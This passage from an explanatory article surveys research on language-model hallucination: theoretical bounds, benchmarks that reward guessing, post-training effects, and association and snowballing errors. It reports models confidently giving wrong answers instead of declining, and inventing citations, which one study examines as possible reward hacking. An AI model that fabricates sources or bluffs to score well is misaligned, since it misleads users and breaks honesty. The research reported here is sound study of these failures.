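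These standards are very strict. A model fails if it gives even a tiny probability to one invalid string, so the theorem does not predict how often a model will hallucinate. It also fails if it leaves out a single valid string, although no user needs a chatbot that could produce every true sentence. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the task remains impossible even if the model may omit any finite number of valid strings, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that a model with breadth must sometimes hallucinate, but that it can keep the rate to a minimum.

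Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for any list that one can number, a model can achieve both breadth and validity if it is also shown examples of invalid strings. In the example with integers, learning that −6 is invalid would settle the question at once. They suggest that feedback in post-training could supply such examples. In mathematics, a proof checker gives similar feedback whenever it rejects a faulty proof. Das and Srivastava likewise expect that feedback could let a model keep innovating while hallucinating less.

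### Where the proofs stop

The singleton and innovation theorems both assume that nothing in the corpus helps distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. That assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic. Even if no document contains "245 + 821 = 1,066" or "245 + 821 = 1,067", a model that has learned to add assigns the first a higher probability. Kalai and Vempala accept this, and write that there is "no statistical reason" for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow a rule.

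Many facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of their bound that allows for some of this, in which some unseen facts may be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. The bound weakens as *r* grows. If many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, *r* becomes too large for the bound to be useful, and a model that learned their habits might well hallucinate less.

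The framework also defines a fact unusually. As Das and Srivastava point out, it has no "*semantic* notion of truth", and counts a statement as a fact only if the source has some chance of producing it. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture could count as a hallucination under this definition, as it does if hallucination is defined as anything that no document states. The innovation theorem therefore shows that guessing at unseen facts almost always produces falsehoods, but not that reasoning beyond the training data does.

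The bound based on judging is more general because it does not assume that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For derivable truths, though, *m* depends on how well the model has learned to reason, and the proof allows *m* to be small.

The singleton theorem also leaves many errors unexplained, because it sets only a minimum error rate. For facts that the corpus repeats, that minimum is close to zero, yet BLOOM still got many questions about such facts wrong. Models also invent academic references, even though most papers appear in several places, such as publication lists and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for models to invent them, and suggest that limited capacity may be one reason they do.

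The results about calibration apply to a model only as long as it keeps roughly the probabilities that pretraining favours, whereas the proofs that hallucination is inevitable apply to any computable model. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program to which the calibration results don't apply. It looks up questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would be terrible at predicting text. Post-training can move a language model some way towards this behaviour, although developers often judge the result with tests that reward guessing.

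## Does post-training cause false answers or cure them?

Post-training can both prevent false answers and cause them. It can teach a model to say "I don't know" where a base model would guess, which is why Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable. Training on which answers people prefer has also reduced some errors that models copy from the web, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But post-training can also make a model answer when it should decline.

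Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. It does not seem to have more knowledge, because when both models were instructed to guess if unsure, they answered nearly every question, and GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was right on only about 9 percent of the extra questions it answered, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

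### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by giving it and 0 by declining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by never declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

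"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong. These included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which a model's repair to software either passes the tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies to real users out of 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, and a marker might well decide that "I don't know" doesn't help. Language models that mark answers also sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further favours bluffing.

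Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and the version to release. Kalai and colleagues illustrated this with a simple remedy for hallucination. A model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. This reduced both wrong and right answers in all four leading models they tested. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

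This account of the incentives is convincing, but it contains little evidence about how developers responded to them. Developers can evidently resist the incentives when they want to. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 percent of the questions and o4-mini less than 3 percent, though both came from the same company, which faced the same leaderboards.

In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala also attributed the poorer calibration of post-trained models to penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. But poorer calibration is not always a sign of harm, since a base model that stops guessing also becomes less calibrated.

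### What a mistake should cost

The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

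points for answering. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and decline below it.

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 (0.5/0.5), 3 points for 0.75 (0.75/0.25), and 9 points for 0.9 (0.9/0.1). The 2025 preprint misprints the 3-point penalty as 2. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

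| Threshold | Cost of a mistake | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Even the smallest of these penalties, 1 point per mistake, reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. On the original questions, GPT-5-mini averages −4.8 points per hundred and o4-mini averages −56.2, so both would have scored higher by answering nothing.

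Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and, formerly, the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do so in mainstream benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. If the penalty is hidden, the choice of penalty affects which model scores best, because a higher penalty favors models that decline more often, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it declines.

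Kalai and colleagues then repeated their test of the remedy, this time stating the scoring in each question. The remedy now improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Declining makes no sense when the penalty is zero, so for that case they changed the remedy to have the model pick the better of its two answers. With a penalty of 1 point, Gemini 3 Pro's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Developers who used these scores would have a reason to adopt the remedy.

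They concede that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

### Learning to answer without knowing

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. If those answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, imitating them may teach it to state things it has no basis for.

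*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions, varying how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than facts it already knew. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, such fine-tuning can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. Stopping early therefore avoids much of the increase.

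PaLM 2 is an old model, and the experiment used short questions with one-line answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. The result does show that training a model on entirely true answers can make it less truthful if those answers are new to it.

### Rewards for answering and for declining

Reinforcement learning can create an incentive to guess during training. Suppose a model declines to answer a math problem in half of its attempts and solves it in one in ten of the rest. If only a correct solution earns a reward, declining earns no more than a wrong answer. Training makes the model more likely to repeat its successful attempts, all of which are answers, so it gradually declines less often. If every training problem has a solution, training never encourages the model to decline.

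*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured this using maths problems that lacked information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning cut how often models declined such problems by more than 80 percent in some cases. When unanswerable problems made up 10 percent of the training data, the models recovered much of their ability to decline and lost little accuracy on ordinary problems. They also became better at declining factual questions, which suggests that they had learned a more general skill than spotting defective maths problems.

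The other approach is to change the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with a threshold of 0.5. It reports that this reduced hallucinations by 28.9 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, across four sets of factual questions. But a model that would get most of its training questions wrong can raise its score from below zero to zero by declining every question, so developers have to include enough questions it can answer.

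Reinforcement learning increases or reduces guessing depending on whether a wrong answer earns a lower reward than an honest refusal, so it is not in itself the cause of the problem.

### Fabricated citations

Post-training could encourage models to invent references, because an answer with sources looks better than one without, and checking the sources takes work. Naboulsi (2026) tested whether it does in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure, which here would be whether an answer is well sourced rather than just looks it. Naboulsi publicly registered his predictions and methods before questioning any model.

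He wrote 900 questions about American federal court cases, academic research and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, and another third asked about real but obscure works that had been cited between 2 and 49 times. The rest asked about works that don't exist, so they had no correct citation. To check that these works didn't exist, he searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any question with a near match.

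The main experiment used twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. For each model, he tested the base version, the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. He counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was.

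For the obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final ones. The base models gave a citation in only 5 to 21 percent of their answers, compared with 76 to 84 percent for the final models. The base models' low figure isn't evidence of honesty, because they had fewer chances to invent a citation.

Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, which multiplied the odds of a fabricated answer by about 10 across all the questions. After preference training the odds were 17 times those of the base model, and they stayed there after the final stage. This fits poorly with the idea that models learned to fabricate mainly by optimizing for a reward, since supervised fine-tuning only trains them to imitate samples. People may have chosen those samples because they looked well sourced, but we can't tell from the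 experiment.

#### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. In one version of the prompt, Naboulsi also asked for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers across all three kinds of question.

| | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
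| Post-trained models | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations changed the post-trained models' fabrication rate by 47.8 points more than the base models' rate, and the gap exceeded 40 points in each of the three subjects. A longer answer has more room for citations, so the test also included a prompt for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources. The post-trained models fabricated about 28 points less often under that prompt than when asked for citations, so length explains only part of the increase.

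Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and the gap between post-trained and base models was still 41.5 points. But fabrication didn't fall in every base model. When asked for citations, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B went from 47.8 to 71.7 percent fabricated answers, much like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

A more useful instruction was that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation. It lowered the share of answers with any citation from 68 percent, for the question alone, to 32 percent across the twelve checkpoints.

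#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for the obscure works. A model can rarely recall an obscure reference and can never recall one that doesn't exist. He reasoned that if this inability were the whole explanation for fabrication, the model should behave much the same in both cases. Its behavior should differ if the reward mattered too, because the honest answer is different in each case.

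The prediction failed, because fabrication rose about as much for the obscure works as for the famous ones. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. With fifteen, the chance was 83 percent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. This is reasonable evidence against a tendency specific to obscure works. It is weaker evidence against the incentive account in general, because a marker who never checks sources would reward an invented source equally for any kind of question.

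To see which answers such a marker would prefer, Naboulsi trained a simple program to compare answers by their number of citations, their format and how plausible the authors and journals looked. The program had no information about whether the citations were real. It rated the final OLMo model's answer higher than the base model's 86 percent of the time, but showed almost no preference when the two answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The experiment doesn't show whether the developers' training contained such a reward.

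#### A simpler explanation

Post-training also teaches models to do what users ask. A model asked for two citations, with no way to look any up, can comply only by recalling or inventing them. Fabrication could therefore be a side effect of training models to follow requests, even without any reward for looking well sourced. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't rule this out, since the prompt for longer answers tests for length, not compliance. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. His answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven".

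Both explanations attribute much of the cause to post-training. Pretraining may have left the models without the missing reference, but it was mostly the post-trained models, not the base models, that supplied one anyway.

The differences between the percentages are more reliable than the exact percentages. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi checked it against 150 citations that he alone had labelled. It caught 78 percent of the fabricated ones, and 78 percent of those it flagged were fabricated. Partway through the work, the model became more likely to label a citation fabricated, although tests found no sign that this affected one training stage more than another. The 47.8-point gap includes a correction for fabricated citations that an earlier database check had accepted as real. Without that correction, the gap was 33.5 points, which is still large.

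The study tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about the leading commercial systems, which have probably improved on their predecessors. Earlier work that Naboulsi cites found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's academic references were fabricated, compared with 18 percent of GPT-4's. Search doesn't remove the problem either. In another study he cites, commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they consult a database of cases before answering.

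### How often leading models guess

The most informative recent figures come from the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in February 2026. They published each model's accuracy and its score when 1 point is deducted for each wrong answer. Accuracy minus that score gives the share of wrong answers, and the model declined the rest of the questions. The figures below may be off by about a point because of rounding.

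| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and a chatbot makes far fewer errors on everyday questions. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the last column separates a model's knowledge from its readiness to guess. Gemini answered the most questions correctly by a wide margin, but when it didn't have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. Claude answered the fewest correctly and declined about half of the questions it didn't get right.

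Claude's caution kept it from giving some correct answers. When it was prompted to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent. If it then answered nearly every question, it was right on roughly a quarter of those it had previously declined. Whether caution is worth losing those correct answers depends on how much harm the wrong ones would do.

Grading may be starting to change. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, although its 50 percent confidence threshold for answering won't suit every purpose. They also note that Google has used accuracy as its main figure for SimpleQA, which the test's designers did not intend. Net scoring by one company is a small change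 when nine benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question made the four models more careful, but not careful enough. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty to 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

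## Why do models give false answers about things they know?

Models give false answers even about facts they have learned, so a model that declined every question it had no answer to would still make mistakes. Researchers can show this by asking about the same fact in two ways. If a model answers correctly in one conversation and contradicts that answer in another, the error is unlikely to come from missing knowledge.

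### Einstein or Witten

Hu, Tong and colleagues built a test from pairs of very similar scientists in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short description that fits both people, then added a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model being tested has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

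As check questions, Hu and colleagues asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten had. They gave 2,925 such problems to four models, each at two reasoning settings, with web search turned off.

| Model and reasoning setting | Error rate | Error rate when both checks were right | Error rate otherwise | Share of errors made with both checks right |
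|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
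| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |

The last column is easy to misread. Gemini passed both checks on 97 percent of the problems, so most of its few errors had to be on those problems. The third column is more informative. Claude at its low setting passed both checks on 2,233 problems and still chose the wrong scientist in 424 of them. For DeepSeek without reasoning, passing both checks lowered the error rate only from 41 to 34 percent. At most 5.5 percent of any configuration's errors were on problems where it failed both checks.

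The check questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model could pass them by luck. But a model that guessed both answers at random would fail both as often as it passed both, and no configuration failed both on more than 51 problems. A model that knew one answer and guessed the other would pass more often, but it would still have known enough to solve the problem, since only one of the two scientists fits.

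When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst error rate fell from 37.2 to 3.4 percent. The models could evidently compare two people, but they had trouble doing so with facts stored in their weights, much as models often fail to combine two facts from memory.

Gemini helped write the problems, so its low error rates may overstate its accuracy. All eight configurations missed the same ten problems, including one about an award with Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold as the rival candidates. Hu and colleagues think this shows that the models share misleading associations, but a few wrong entries in the answer key would produce the same result.

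### Walk or drive

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and only 5 of 53 models in a later test answered correctly every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces a reply that lists reasons why driving such a short distance is inefficient. Presumably all leading models know that washing a car requires the car.

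Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday problems of this kind, each with two options. In one problem, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini chose the wrong option in 3.6 percent of the problems, GPT-5.2 in 8.8 percent, Claude in 16.2 percent and DeepSeek in 36.4 percent. On 211 of the problems, at least one model chose wrongly.

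A correct answer to such a problem can also be misleading. A model may answer "drive" because it accounted for the car, or because it treats driving as the safe option. To distinguish these reasons, Li and colleagues removed the hidden requirement. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the sensible answer is to walk. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or so, such as moving a couch or a lamp, and had people confirm that the edit reverses the right choice.

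All ten models tested assumed requirements that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement every time it held, but also acted as if it held in 18 percent of the cases where it didn't. The human raters made the same mistake about 10 percent of the time. Problems like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

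### When a frequent association wins

Hu and colleagues explain these errors as a competition between two associations. One is frequent in the training corpus, such as the link between short distances and walking. The other is the one the problem calls for, between washing a car and bringing it. Let π₁ be how often the misleading association occurs in the corpus and π₂ how often the needed one does. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how strongly the prompt supports each. The odds that the model follows the misleading association are then

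(π₁/π₂) × (*w*₁/*w*₂).

Their main theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. This sets *w*₁/*w*₂ to 1, so only the frequencies matter. If the link between short distances and walking is 50 times as common as the competing link, the model favours walking by 50 to 1, whatever the user wants to do at the destination.

Taken literally, this assumption is false for the problems the theory is meant to explain. If the decisive fact had no influence, a model would pick the same scientist no matter which one the fact ruled out, and it would do little better than guess. But even the worst configuration was right 63 percent of the time, and the best 97.5 percent.

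Hu and colleagues say the assumption suits candidates that rarely appear together in the corpus. When a model has often seen two candidates together, it can learn which details distinguish them, and the assumption fails. But they chose scientists with similar fields, awards and careers, who probably appear together more often than most.

Li and colleagues used the car-wash question to measure how strongly seven open models preferred walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. Within each model, the car wash lowered the odds of walking by roughly the same factor at every distance, from about 7 in one model to about 24,000 in another. But the preference for walking still fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, although the right answer for the car wash is to drive at any distance.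 Six of the models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and changed to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh recommended driving because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

The wording of a prompt can also affect the answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model write down the situation and the task before it answers. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the 17 trials it answered correctly, and as getting the person there in the 3 it got wrong. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that with Claude Sonnet 4.6 this method gave the right answer in all 100 trials when used alone, but in only 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 when it was part of two longer prompts. These scores don't rule out that the method simply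 favours driving. Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of prompt and model on their pairs, and only one clearly made a model better at telling when a requirement applied.

A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Hu and colleagues show that if the prompt can strengthen or weaken each association by at most a factor of *B*, the misleading association still outweighs the correct one whenever it is more than *B*² times as common. The factor is squared because the prompt can strengthen the correct association and weaken the misleading one. With *B* = 5, a ratio above 25 is enough. But this version makes no prediction about a particular question until someone measures both *B* and the frequencies, and Hu and colleagues measured neither.

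Hu and colleagues tested the simplest version of the frequency explanation, that models choose the more famous scientist, and found the opposite. Claude at its low setting erred in 17 percent of problems when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and in 34 percent when he or she was not. Every other configuration showed the same pattern. They suggest the misleading association is more specific, perhaps between a person and a particular award or university. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it.

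Better evidence that frequency causes such errors comes from training models on controlled data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, as if "North Korea" had drowned out "singer". To study this, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements in two groups. The groups shared most of their wording but differed in a detail that determined the right answer, and one group was from 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They then measured how often the models gave the common group's answer to a prompt from the rare group, relative to how often they gave it where it was correct. This rate followed

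*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀),

where *P* is the ratio between the groups' frequencies and α and *P*₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The rate also rose when the decisive detail made up less of the sentence, and when the model was larger.

Every statement in this training data was correct, and the rare answers were included, so the experiment shows that an imbalance alone can produce false answers. The formula can't hold for every ratio, because the rate would eventually exceed 100 percent. Artificial statements also give a model little to go on besides frequency. The finding about size seems to conflict with the general improvement of larger models, which learn many more rare facts from natural text.

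### Facts that a model holds but does not give

A model may also fail to state a fact when the question contains no obvious trap. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who made a vehicle or wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge, *K*, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

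The score can come from outside or inside the model. An outside score uses the probability that the model gives an answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the inside score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's internal numbers on other questions.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, "Volvo" 1.2 percent and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the right answer higher in three of them, so *K* was 0.375. The classifier ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so *K* was 1.

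On average, *K* was 40 percent higher when measured with the inside score than with the best outside score, with a gap ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21 to 24 percent, because the correct answer was often not among them. Adding the correct answer to the sample by hand raised accuracy to 32 percent.

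The classifier had not trained on these facts, so the information it used to rank the answers very probably came from the model's weights. Whether to call that information knowledge is debatable. A model that never gives the right answer doesn't know it in the behavioural sense. Picking out a right answer is also easier than producing one, and here a classifier added to the model did the picking.

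Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-visited ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 85 percent of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63 percent of those from the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. This suggests that the reversal curse is partly a failure of recall, at least for facts from natural text.

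### Errors that begin during writing

Some errors occur because the program picks each token at random according to its probability. If a model assigns a probability of 70 percent to the right answer and 30 percent to a wrong one, it will be wrong three times in ten. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls the randomness by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability falls from 30 percent to about 16. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

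*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy on factual questions fell steadily as the temperature rose, and that small models sometimes lost more than 60 percent of their accuracy. But lowering the temperature helps only if the most probable answer is right. At a temperature of zero, Gemma would say every time that BMW makes the Volvo B58. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures from 0 to 1 on questions about supplied documents. Zero gave the best accuracy in 60 percent of cases. Accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between the best and worst temperatures, but by more than 70 between the best and worst models. Random sampling therefore seems to be a minor cause of error at ordinary settings.

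A wrong token can lead to more errors once it is part of the text the model is continuing. In pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of a passage somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own writing, including any mistakes. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias and describes how one early mistake can set off a chain of others.

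*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect in the first ChatGPT model and GPT-4. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and justified this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no. When shown their own false justifications in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. Every claim in this test was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised these figures.

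Raising the temperature did not help, but asking the models to think step by step before answering did. This removed all the errors on one of the three question sets and most of the errors on the other two. Current reasoning models do this by default, so the original examples are mainly of historical interest. However, *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that reasoning models commonly misstate facts they know because of the surrounding reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) observes that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities both to make mistakes and to correct them. *MedBench v5* (2026) found that models in medical conversations tended to keep unsupported claims and reuse them in later diagnoses, and that contradicting them did not reliably stop this.

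In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured snowballing in long factual answers by open models. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model's claims were false 29 percent of the time after a true claim and about 50 percent of the time after a false one.

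False claims might also cluster because some topics are harder. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims, and then tested a way to prevent the false ones. While a model was writing, a stronger model also scored the possible next tokens. When the two models' scores for a token differed by an unusually large amount, the program made that token less likely. This prevented 35 to 74 percent of later false claims. The stronger model may have supplied some knowledge as well as stopping earlier false claims from leading to more.

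The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable needs qualifying. In short biographies, a 32-billion-parameter model's error rate rose from about 14 percent at the start of an answer to about 45 percent at the end. The smallest model's error rate started at 97 percent, so it could barely rise. Over whole answers, evidence supported 65 percent of the larger model's claims and 9 percent of the smallest model's.

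*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) connects snowballing with the competition between associations. Words already in the text make the answers associated with them more likely, as when a mention of *The Lion King* raises the chance of "Elton John". On this view, a model's own mistake misleads it in the same way that the short distance does in the car-wash question.

### Two ways to blame the training data

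When people blame a false answer on a model's training, they may mean that the training text lacked the needed fact or that something in the text misled the model. A missing fact explains a false answer about a birthday that no document states. It doesn't explain the Einstein problem, because a model that can say Einstein won the Nobel Prize has already learned that fact. A misleading association may still explain that error, since the model would have learned the association from the training text too.

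The two explanations call for different remedies. Adding a missing birthday to the corpus gives the model a chance to learn it, but adding one more statement about Einstein's prize would do almost nothing. Changing the proportions could help, though slowly. By the formula from the overshadowing experiments, reducing the error by moving from a ratio of 100:1 to 10:1 would take ten times as many statements of the rarer fact. Reasoning before answering takes less effort and often recovers stored facts.

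Supplying the facts in the prompt works whether or not the model already knows them. Adding the scientists' profiles to the prompt removed nearly all the errors, although the models could already answer most of the check questions without them. So when a web search corrects a chatbot's false answer, the chatbot's weights may already have contained the fact.

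## Is hallucination built into the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the real cause of hallucination is the transformer itself, not the training text or the rewards. They wrote the paper as a rebuttal to Kalai and colleagues, and argue that no change to benchmarks or rewards can remove the problem.

Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer learns from text alone, so its internal numbers represent only how words relate to other words. It places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the three often appear together, and nothing in the model refers to the men or the city. Where the corpus has plenty of text on a subject, these associations usually produce true statements. Where the text is sparse, as it is for an obscure scholar, the associations are weak, but the model still has to produce a next token, so it invents something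 that keeps the text coherent, such as a book that doesn't exist. Rewards can make a model write "I don't know" more often, but Ackermann and Emanuilov regard that phrase as one more pattern of words, which appears when a prompt resembles those that preceded it in training. They conclude that only a separate system with access to the facts can eliminate hallucination.

Part of this rebuttal doesn't apply to Kalai and colleagues' argument. They say hallucinations persist because of benchmarks but originate in pretraining, and they support the second claim with a bound that holds for any calibrated model of text, whether or not it is a transformer. They also doubt that writing one token at a time matters much, since people produce one word at a time too.

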